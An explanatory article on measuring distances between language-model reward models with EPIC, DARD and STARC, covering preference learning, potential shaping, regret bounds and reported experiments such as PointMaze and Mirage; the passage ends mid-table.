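# Comparing Language-Model Reward Models with Distances That Ignore Shaping and Scale: EPIC, DARD and STARC

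## Reward models, and when two of them count as the same

A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that gives a numerical score to a language model's response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training ("fine-tuning") pushes the language model towards responses that score well. A well-known early example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how human comparisons served as the reward signal that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

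Training a language model with either of two reward models can lead to the same behaviour even when their scores are very different, and to different behaviour even when their scores are similar. A distance between reward models should therefore ignore the harmless differences and measure the rest. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) are distances of this kind. Researchers built them for control tasks such as mazes and simulated robots, where "harmless" has an exact meaning, and it takes some work to see how much of that meaning carries over to text.

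### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons because people are poor at giving marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found early on that labellers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, so they asked them to pick the best of four continuations instead. Pairs are the more common format. The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

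P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp r(x, y₁) shows that the probability depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. A two-point lead raises the chance to 88%, and a tie gives 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

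Comparison data therefore can't determine the absolute level of the scores at a given prompt, however much of it is collected. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% probability as scores of 102 and 101. A reward model could add 50 points to every answer to a cooking question, subtract 50 from every answer to a question about tax law, and fit the comparisons exactly as well as before, because labellers only compare answers to the same question. Such a change is called a prompt-only shift here, meaning an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by such a shift, and note that equivalent rewards induce the same preference distribution.

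In principle, the rate at which labellers disagree with the model also reveals the scale of the scores, since doubling them all turns that 73% into 88%. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for sequential tasks. Noisy comparisons therefore carry more information than noiseless ones, which reveal only an order. But they stress that the result needs unlimited data and labellers who err in precisely the way the formula assumes. Practitioners mostly treat the scale as arbitrary, so a reward model's scores partly reflect how someone chose to normalise them. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) says that a reward model that learns only from comparisons has an arbitrary scale. The training procedure in that work regularly reset the scores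 to mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, a value the researchers picked by experiment because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. Ziegler and colleagues chose mean 0 and variance 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still warns that raw reward-model outputs can have any scale and offset, and recommends subtracting the mean score at each prompt.

### Text generation as a decision process

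The theory behind the distances speaks of policies and environments, so it needs translating. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). This consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s (it depends on s and a alone, which is the "Markov" part);
- a distribution over starting states;
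- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition;
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment supplies the states, actions and transitions, but somebody has to design or learn the reward.

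Regret is the natural measure of the damage done by training a policy on the wrong reward. The regret of using reward B in place of reward A is the best return that any policy can achieve under A, minus the return under A of a policy that is optimal for B. If the best return is 10 and the policy optimal for B gets 7, the regret is 3. Regret is zero when B's optimal policy is also optimal for A, however different the two reward functions are.

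Text generation fits this framework easily. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the state as the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the action as the next token. The transition appends that token to the state with probability one, so "The cat" followed by "sat" becomes "The cat sat". The policy is the language model. A special token ends the response, after which there are no more rewards. RLHF typically uses no discount, so γ = 1.

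Because the learned score belongs to a whole response, one can equally well treat the prompt as the only state and the entire response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that classical RLHF mixes this view with the token-by-token one, since it learns the reward for whole responses and then optimizes token by token. The reward model gives a score only at the final token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the usual arrangement. It matters for EPIC, DARD and STARC because they compare rewards on transitions, and almost every transition in a response has a learned reward of zero.

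### Changes that leave optimal policies alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies by return stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. People do this to help a learner along, by paying it for moving to more promising states. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards sum to

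[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the discount is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

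This is half of a theorem from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The other half is that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward can make a bad policy look optimal.

A famous experiment from 1998 illustrates the second half. Klassen (2016) describes it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. In Klassen's toy version, each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step forward, going one step forward and one step back earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point, so a cyclist who does this forever earns more than one who finishes. If the bonus instead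 comes from a potential that rises by 3 per step, the backward step loses the 3 points again, the loop loses 2 points as it did originally, and the goal is again worth reaching. Klassen also shows that shaping with a potential lowers the value of a state by Φ(s) under every policy, not only the optimal one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

When γ = 1, as is usual for text, the term at the end does not fade, so the argument needs the potential to be zero where a response ends. The shaping that the theorem allows then only subtracts Φ(x) from the total reward of a response to prompt x. This shift depends only on the prompt, so preference data cannot detect it.

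Which reward functions count as the same depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless if every reward function compatible with the data gives the same answer in the application. Someone who wants an optimal policy for any environment can ignore differences in scaling and shaping. Someone who knows the environment can also ignore rewards on impossible transitions, because they have no effect there. In text, nearly all conceivable transitions are impossible; for example, adding "sat" to "The cat" never produces "Once upon a time". Someone who wants a policy other than the optimal one may not be able to ignore as much.

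### The objective that fine-tuning actually uses

That last case is the normal one for language models. Developers do not look for the policy with the highest expected score. They maximize what is called the KL-regularized objective:

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here π is the language model being trained, and ρ is the reference model, which is the same model before fine-tuning. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved from ρ. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) over responses that π generates. If fine-tuning makes a response ten times as probable, its log ratio is ln 10, or about 2.3, so its reward is reduced by about 2.3β.

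The number β sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the reference model unless departing from it earns much more reward, while a small β lets it depart for smaller gains. The optimum has a closed form, so each combination of reward model and β determines a single tuned policy.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using the penalty. It keeps some variety in the responses, and it keeps the model to responses for which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on style, labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful, so the penalty, rather than the reward, had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues add that without the penalty a model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

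A prompt-only shift is still harmless here, because it adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. Positive scaling can change which policy is best, because multiplying the scores by ten doesn't change the penalty.

### How not to compare two reward models

Averaging the gap between two reward models' scores on the same responses can make equivalent models look further apart than models that disagree. Suppose model A scores three responses to a prompt 1, 2 and 3, model B scores them 101, 102 and 103, and model C scores them 1, 3 and 2. The average gap is 100 points between A and B, and two thirds of a point between A and C. Yet A and B would have exactly the same effect in fine-tuning, while C gives its highest score to a different response.

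Pearson correlation does better. To compute it, take the covariance of the two sets of scores and divide by the product of their standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it does not change if one adds a constant to either set or multiplies it by a positive number. For A and B it is 1, for A and C it is 0.5. (It removes one constant from the whole pool of scores, however. Over many prompts a prompt-only shift is a different constant at each prompt, and plain correlation lets that through.)

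The goal is a pseudometric, which is a distance that is never negative, is zero between any object and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Unlike a true metric, a pseudometric can be zero between different objects, which is needed here because rewards that differ only by harmless changes should be at distance zero. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced EPIC, describes a practical use of the triangle inequality. If the true reward is hard to evaluate, one can measure its distance to an easier stand-in once. If that distance is at most ε, any new reward model is at most ε further from the true reward than from the stand-in.

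The traditional alternative is to train a policy on each reward and compare what the policies do. This is appealing because behaviour is what people care about, but it is slow. In slides on the EPIC paper, Gleave and colleagues give a running time of 4 hours and 6 minutes for the policy-training method in a simple control task, against 17 seconds for a rough EPIC estimate. A much more precise estimate took nearly two hours, so the gap depends on how much accuracy one wants. Policy training takes more computation with language models. In the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, training a single policy took two million sampled responses, using a model of 774 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

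The worse problem is that a trained policy reflects both the reward and the optimizer. A bad policy may mean that the reward model is wrong, or that training failed on a good one, which Gleave and colleagues call a false negative. Ziegler and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with language models. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target KL divergence. If the seed alone can cause such differences, a difference between two tuned models is weak evidence of a difference between their reward models, unless one trains several policies with each reward model.

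A good policy can also mislead us about the learned reward. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the test appears successful. If the environment then changes so that A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

There are broadly four ways to compare reward models. EPIC compares them without reference to any environment and ignores only changes that would be harmless in every environment. DARD and STARC use what is known about the environment, so that rewards on impossible transitions need not distort the result. A third approach is to derive the distance from the KL-regularized objective and count two reward models as the same when fine-tuning on them would ideally give the same language model. The fourth is to keep judging reward models by the policies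 trained on them, despite the expense and noise, on the view that only those policies matter.

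## Comparing rewards without reference to an environment: EPIC

People often use a learned reward in a different environment from the one where they learned it. For example, a robot that learned to tidy one kitchen will have to work in others. Even when the environment stays the same, its designers usually know the states, actions and discount exactly, but must find out by trial where runs start and what each action leads to. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to work without knowing the starting states or the effects of actions. It compares two rewards on any transitions, including ones that are impossible in the training environment, because they might be possible in another.

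"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" uses two rewards, Path and Cliff, for an agent on a three-by-three grid to illustrate the danger of relying on one environment. If every move succeeds, the agent does best under both rewards by walking along the middle row, so someone who compared policies trained on each could conclude that the rewards are equivalent. If the agent is likely to slip, it does best under Cliff by walking along the top row instead. It receives a penalty of 1 there but avoids the risk of falling off the cliff, which carries a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reflects a difference that affects the agent's best behaviour only when it is likely to slip.

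EPIC treats rewards R_A and R_B as equivalent when they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, that is, when for some constant λ greater than zero and some potential Φ,

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It stops there because, by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, no other addition is harmless in every environment.

Outside benchmarks there is rarely a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest that one can still measure the distances among reward models built with different methods or data, and look for clusters. If several methods arrived at much the same reward, it is more likely to be right. (This is weaker evidence when the models share labellers or training data, because they will then share some mistakes too.)

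### Removing the shaping

EPIC works in two steps. It replaces each reward by a standard representative, called its canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping. Then it measures how well the two canonical forms correlate. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters stand for the transition in question. The capital letters are random variables, with S and S′ drawn independently from a distribution over states and A drawn from a distribution over actions. Whoever makes the comparison chooses both distributions.

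The formula is easier to read with a name for one recurring quantity. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

So canonicalization is itself a kind of shaping, with m as the potential, plus a constant. Each of the three added terms cancels one effect of whatever shaping the reward already contains:

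- **−m(s)** cancels the potential of the state that the agent leaves. A potential of 10 at s lowers the reward of every transition out of s by 10. It therefore lowers m(s) by 10 as well, and subtracting m(s) puts the 10 back.
- **γm(s′)** cancels the potential of the state that the agent enters. A potential of 10 at s′ raises the reward of every transition into s′ by 10γ. It also lowers m(s′) by 10, so adding γm(s′) takes the 10γ away again.
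- **−γM** cancels the constant that remains, because the averages m(s) and m(s′) themselves contain the average potential of a random next state. It also cancels any constant that someone has added to all rewards.

In the canonical form, as Gleave and colleagues put it in their slides, the mean reward for leaving any state is zero.

In a two-state example, a robot is either in the hall or the kitchen. It receives a reward of 4 for going from the hall to the kitchen and 0 for every other transition. The discount is ½, the reward does not depend on the action, and both rooms are equally likely in the distribution over states. The average reward is then (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for transitions that start in the hall and 0 for those that start in the kitchen, so M is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is 4 + ½ × 0 − 2 − ½ × 1 = 1.5.

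Now shape this reward with a potential of 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Going to the kitchen earns an extra ½ × 10 − 0 = 5, so it pays 9, while the way back costs 10. The averages become 4.5 for the hall, −7.5 for the kitchen and −1.5 overall. The canonical reward for going to the kitchen is 9 + ½ × (−7.5) − 4.5 − ½ × (−1.5), which is 1.5 again. The other transitions agree too:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
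|---|---|---|---|
| hall → hall | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| hall → kitchen | 4 | 9 | 1.5 |
| kitchen → hall | 0 | −10 | 0.5 |
| kitchen → kitchen | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |

The cancellation requires S and S′ to have the same distribution. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show that if they do not, a remainder is left, equal to γ times the difference between the average potential of S and that of S′. This remainder is the same for every transition, so it does not affect the correlation in the next step, which ignores constants. But when one estimates the averages from a limited set of observed transitions, the average for one state covers different next states from the average for another, and some of the shaping remains. In their example, a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time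 can make fewer than 400 of them. They regard EPIC as theoretically rigorous but suited only to data that contain most of the transitions.

A broad distribution over states and actions also limits the effect of a single wrong reward value. Gleave and colleagues derive exactly how much an error on one transition can change the shaping that canonicalization applies. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, an error of 1 changes it by at most about 0.0025. If the distribution puts most of its weight on a few states, an error in one of them can change the canonical reward of many other transitions.

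If the reward depends only on the state that the agent enters, m(s) is the same for all states, so canonicalization only subtracts the average reward and does not affect correlations. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this fact to compute EPIC distances directly from the correlation of the raw rewards.

### Measuring the difference that remains

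The second step uses the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Here ρ is their Pearson correlation over the coverage distribution, which is the distribution of transitions used to compare the rewards. The distance is 0 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, √½ (about 0.71) when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) accordingly treats 0 as "same optimal policies" and about 0.7 as "unrelated". The distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. Small distances mean very high correlations. For example, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

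Scale and shift don't affect correlation because it is computed from standardized values. To standardize a variable X, we subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. If we replace X by 3X + 7, the mean triples and rises by 7, and the standard deviation triples. Subtracting the new mean removes the 7 and dividing by the new standard deviation removes the 3, so the standardized values don't change. A negative multiplier would reverse the sign of the correlation.

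The square root makes the result a pseudometric. The average squared difference between two standardized variables is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D², so D is half their root-mean-square distance and satisfies the triangle inequality. The simpler quantity 1 − ρ can violate it. If the correlation is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and −0.5 between A and C, then 1 − ρ is 0.5 for each of the first two pairs and 1.5 for the third, which is more than their sum. The Pearson distances for the same pairs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.87, which satisfy the inequality.

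In the two-room example, the EPIC distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0, while the Pearson distance between the raw rewards is 0.26. A reward of 4 for staying in the kitchen is at EPIC distance 0.75 from the original, which makes sense because the robot should now stay put rather than go back and forth.

Ignoring constant shifts is safe when the discount is below 1 and the task never ends. Adding a constant c to every reward is then the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, and it changes all returns by the same amount. But in text generation, the discount is usually 1 and responses differ in length. Adding 0.1 per token would raise the total reward of a 100-token response by 10 and of a 500-token response by 50, a strong incentive to write longer responses. EPIC computed only on transitions within responses would still give a distance of zero between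 the rewards with and without this bonus.

For anything larger than a toy problem, EPIC has to estimate the averages in the canonical form from samples. Gleave and colleagues drew 32,768 transitions for the correlation and 32,768 state-action pairs for the averages. Because the method combines every transition with every pair, this takes over a billion evaluations of the reward. Their quick version used 4,096 of each, or about 17 million evaluations. These numbers are manageable with small networks, but each evaluation takes much more compute when the reward model is the size of a language model, so it is much less certain that EPIC would be faster than training a policy.

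### How much regret a given distance allows

The main theoretical result about EPIC is an upper bound on regret. Suppose the true reward is R_A, but someone trains a policy that is optimal for R_B. For finite numbers of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

The factor K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions the two optimal policies make. For every transition, K times its coverage probability must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If a policy makes some transition with probability one half at its third step, and the coverage distribution gives it probability one in a thousand, K must be at least 500. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and the theorem does not apply.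 A uniform distribution over all transitions always works, but K may then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a ten-by-ten grid with four actions.

‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. The bound includes it because doubling R_A doubles the regret but doesn't change the EPIC distance. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, the total weight of all time steps. At γ = 0.99, the discount in the EPIC experiments, it is 100. At γ = 1 it is infinite, but for episodes of limited length the same argument would give the number of steps instead.

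The proof goes roughly as follows. If two standardized rewards differ little on average over the coverage distribution, they differ on average at most K times as much on the transitions a policy makes, so the policy's returns under the two rewards are close. The policy optimal for B gets the best possible return under B, so it gets nearly the best possible return under A. The factor of 16 comes from three inequalities, which contribute factors of 2, 2 and 4.

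The bound is numerically weak. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, regret can never exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the bound improves on this only when 8 × K × ‖R_A‖₂ × D_EPIC is less than 1. With a K of 10 and a root-mean-square reward of 1, the distance has to be below 0.0125. The bound is more useful in the limit, since regret goes to zero as the distance goes to zero. Gleave and colleagues also prove this convergence for continuous states and actions, if the rewards do not change too abruptly and the coverage distribution has some weight everywhere.

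The theorem holds for any environment with the given states and actions, including untested ones, which is the main advantage over testing policies in a single environment. But K depends on the optimal policies, which depend on the environment, so the same distance can give a useful guarantee in one environment but not in another.

The theorem also doesn't fully cover the way people use EPIC. The proof requires canonical rewards to have mean zero over the coverage distribution, which Gleave and colleagues show when state, action and next state are drawn independently. In most of their experiments, the transitions come from running a policy, so the next state depends heavily on the previous one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that some of the theoretical results fail when EPIC uses one distribution to canonicalize rewards and another to correlate them. The experiments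 are therefore better evidence than the theorem for EPIC as it is usually computed.

The bound is only an upper bound, so a large distance does not imply any regret. If an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies earn the same reward and regret is always zero. No distance between rewards can therefore put a lower limit on regret in every environment. Skalse and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only optimal policies, and they prove that EPIC bounds regret neither from above nor from below under their preferred definition of regret.

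### Two simpler alternatives

Gleave and colleagues had no established method to compare EPIC with, so they invented two. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same episodes. It takes little computation, is easy to implement, and resembles the scatter plots of returns that researchers were already using. If all episodes start in the same state and end in the same state, shaping adds the same constant to every return, so it does not affect ERC.

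If the starting state varies, shaping can make the ERC distance almost anything. Suppose half of the episodes start in one state and half in another, and both rewards are shaped with the same potential, which is very large in the first state. The difference in return between the two groups then outweighs all other variation, and two unrelated rewards appear almost identical. If the potential has opposite signs in the two rewards, they appear to be almost perfect opposites. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves a related result for tasks that never end, showing that shaping preserves preferences between distributions of trajectories if and only if they share a distribution of starting states. In text, the starting state is the prompt, so this is the same problem as prompt-only shifts.

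Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all rewards equivalent to R_A for the one closest to R_B, then divides the remaining gap by the gap between R_B and a reward of zero. The resulting distance is not symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric; in one small example it is ½ in one direction and 1 in the other. The search is also difficult because it involves training a neural network to represent the best potential, and training may stop short of the optimum.

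In a test called PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin, the EPIC distance between pairs of equivalent rewards was less than 0.001. For one such pair, the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56. EPIC also took less than 2 hours to compute, while NPEC took 31 hours according to the paper's main text and a little over 8 according to its table of running times.

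ERC did better in one case. For Hopper, a simulated robot that can either run or do backflips, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflipping reward, as if they had nothing in common. ERC gave lower distances when both rewarded movement in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues accept that ERC may be attractive in some circumstances, but warn against using it alone.

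### Does the distance predict what a policy will earn?

The most important experiment uses PointMaze, in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models on synthetic data generated from the true reward, using four methods. "Regress" learns from numerical reward labels, and "Pref" learns from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, much as language-model reward models do. The other two are versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. One learns a reward that depends only on states, and the other learns a reward that depends on both states and actions.

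They computed each model's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, which consisted of transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that keeps switching between the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward and measured their returns under the true reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. In the table, distances are multiplied by 1,000, and returns closer to zero are better.

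| Reward used for training | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
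| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside for now, the prediction is right. The two rewards with small distances produced policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, and the two with large distances produced bad ones, even after the wall had moved. In a further test, distance and regret fell together during reward-model training.

Still, this result only separates two good rewards from two very bad ones, which almost any sensible measure should be able to do. Under the random policy, Regress and Pref each have a correlation of more than 0.99 with the true reward, while the correlation is 0.35 for the state-only AIRL model and slightly negative for the other AIRL model. Within the good pair, Pref is about twice as far from the true reward in EPIC distance as Regress, yet their returns in the original maze are practically equal, and in the changed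 maze the policy trained on Pref did better than the one trained on the true reward. These results are no evidence that small differences in EPIC distance can be used to rank good reward models.

The AIRL results do support the case for looking at rewards directly. AIRL trains a policy alongside its reward model, and in the original maze these policies earned −5.43 and −5.05, close to expert performance. Someone who looked only at these policies would have approved both rewards. New policies trained from scratch on the same rewards made different transitions, on which the rewards were wrong.

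EPIC was also less sensitive than NPEC and ERC to the choice of coverage distribution. Each learned reward's EPIC distance changed by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and the order of the four models stayed the same. With NPEC, the state-only AIRL model was 96 times as far from the true reward as Pref under the random policy, but only twice as far under the expert policy. With ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to 1.5.

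This robustness has limits. Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately unsuitable distributions. In one, called Jail, the agent could move only within a small square that excluded the goal. There Regress, otherwise the best of the learned rewards, was at a distance of 0.705, close to the value for unrelated rewards. The paper's text says that EPIC changed the order of the models under one unsuitable distribution, but its table shows that this happened under two, Jail and a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

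Mirage is the reward designed to break the method. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot, the "mirage", where it is higher than at the real goal. The spot is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely gets there, and an expert heading for the goal has even less reason to go there.

Under the random policy, Mirage had a distance of 17.0, less than half that of the best learned reward. Under the expert, its distance was 0.05, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. Anyone using either number to choose a reward would have chosen Mirage. But policies trained on it earned about −30 in both mazes, as little as those trained on the worst AIRL model, because Mirage rewards going to the one place where it is wrong.

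The problem became visible with the mixture of expert and random actions. The expert actions often took the agent around the wall and the random ones made it stray from the path to the goal, so it reached the mirage often enough to raise the distance to 397, about the same as for the state-only AIRL model. The confidence intervals under the random policy were also a sign of the problem. Mirage's ran from 3.49 to 35.2, whereas those for the learned rewards were within one per cent of the mean. An estimate varies a lot between samples when it depends on whether they include a few rare transitions. Under the expert distribution, however, there was little sign of this, because Mirage's interval ended at 0.09.

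This is consistent with the theorem, because the policy that is optimal for Mirage spends its time where the random policy rarely goes. K is therefore enormous, and the bound allows a large regret despite the small distance. K is likely to be a problem for language models too, because fine-tuning can make extremely rare responses common. Gleave and colleagues reply that any method that treats a reward model as a black box, including training policies on it, can predict only what happens on the transitions it has tested.

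Yu and colleagues treat a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. Mirage shows that this holds only if the coverage distribution includes the places where a policy trained on the model would go, and one may not know these without training the policy. Covering as much as possible would help include those places, but Gleave and colleagues say in their slides that broad coverage underestimates similarity, while narrow coverage overestimates it. Very broad coverage includes transitions that never happen, such as teleporting through the maze, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which introduced DARD, argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions so unlike its training data.

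## Comparing rewards within a known environment: DARD and STARC

EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible transitions. This does no harm when someone wrote the reward as a formula, because the formula gives the intended value everywhere. But a learned reward network's outputs on impossible transitions are arbitrary, and EPIC averages them into the canonical form of every ordinary transition. The EPIC distance between two reward models may therefore be large even if they agree on everything a robot can do. This is the main objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Blake Wulfe and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute.

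Wulfe and colleagues grant that a difference on impossible transitions can matter if the environment changes. Their objection applies to tasks where the environment will stay much the same, as in many physical settings. Text generation is an extreme case because appending a token always has the same effect.

### Averaging over nearby transitions

DARD needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. The model may be a simulator or a network trained to predict what happens next. DARD then transforms a reward R as follows:

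C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

This looks like EPIC's formula, but EPIC draws its random states from anywhere. Here, S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s by a random action, and S″ is a state that it could reach from s′. After the transformation, DARD takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

Shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each of the four rewards, and these additions cancel. The second reward contributes −γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) in the first, and the third contributes Φ(s), which cancels the −Φ(s). The remaining terms are γ²Φ(S″) from the second reward and −γΦ(S′) from the third, and the last reward cancels them by contributing −γ²Φ(S″) and γΦ(S′).

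The last term is also the one that can include transitions that are impossible under the real dynamics. It evaluates the reward for going from S′ to S″, but S″ is a successor of s′, not of S′. Suppose an agent on a line can move at most one unit per step, and we are transforming the reward for moving from 1 to 2. Then S′ lies between 0 and 2, and S″ lies between 1 and 3, so the last term can include a jump from 0 to 3. Using a true successor of S′ would avoid this, but the γ²Φ terms would then refer to different states and some shaping would remain. Wulfe and colleagues accept the error because a jump of three units is much closer to the training data than a jump across the whole line.

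The averages take a lot of computation. Wulfe and colleagues used 100,000 transitions and 64 actions in one of their test environments, so the last term alone required 64 × 64 = 4,096 reward evaluations per transition, or about 410 million in total.

### Where DARD does better than EPIC, and where it does worse

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. They compared the true reward with five others:

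- "Shaped" is the true reward plus a potential based on the distance to the goal.
- "Feasibility" equals Shaped on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones.
- "Regress" is a network trained to reproduce the values of Shaped on real transitions.
- "Regress, shuffled" is the same kind of network, trained on states and next states paired at random, as in EPIC.
- "Pref" is a network trained on comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

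The table gives distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000 and computed using transitions from a random policy. The returns are what policies trained on each reward earn under the true reward, so higher is better.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
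| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regress, shuffled | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regress | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Pref | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

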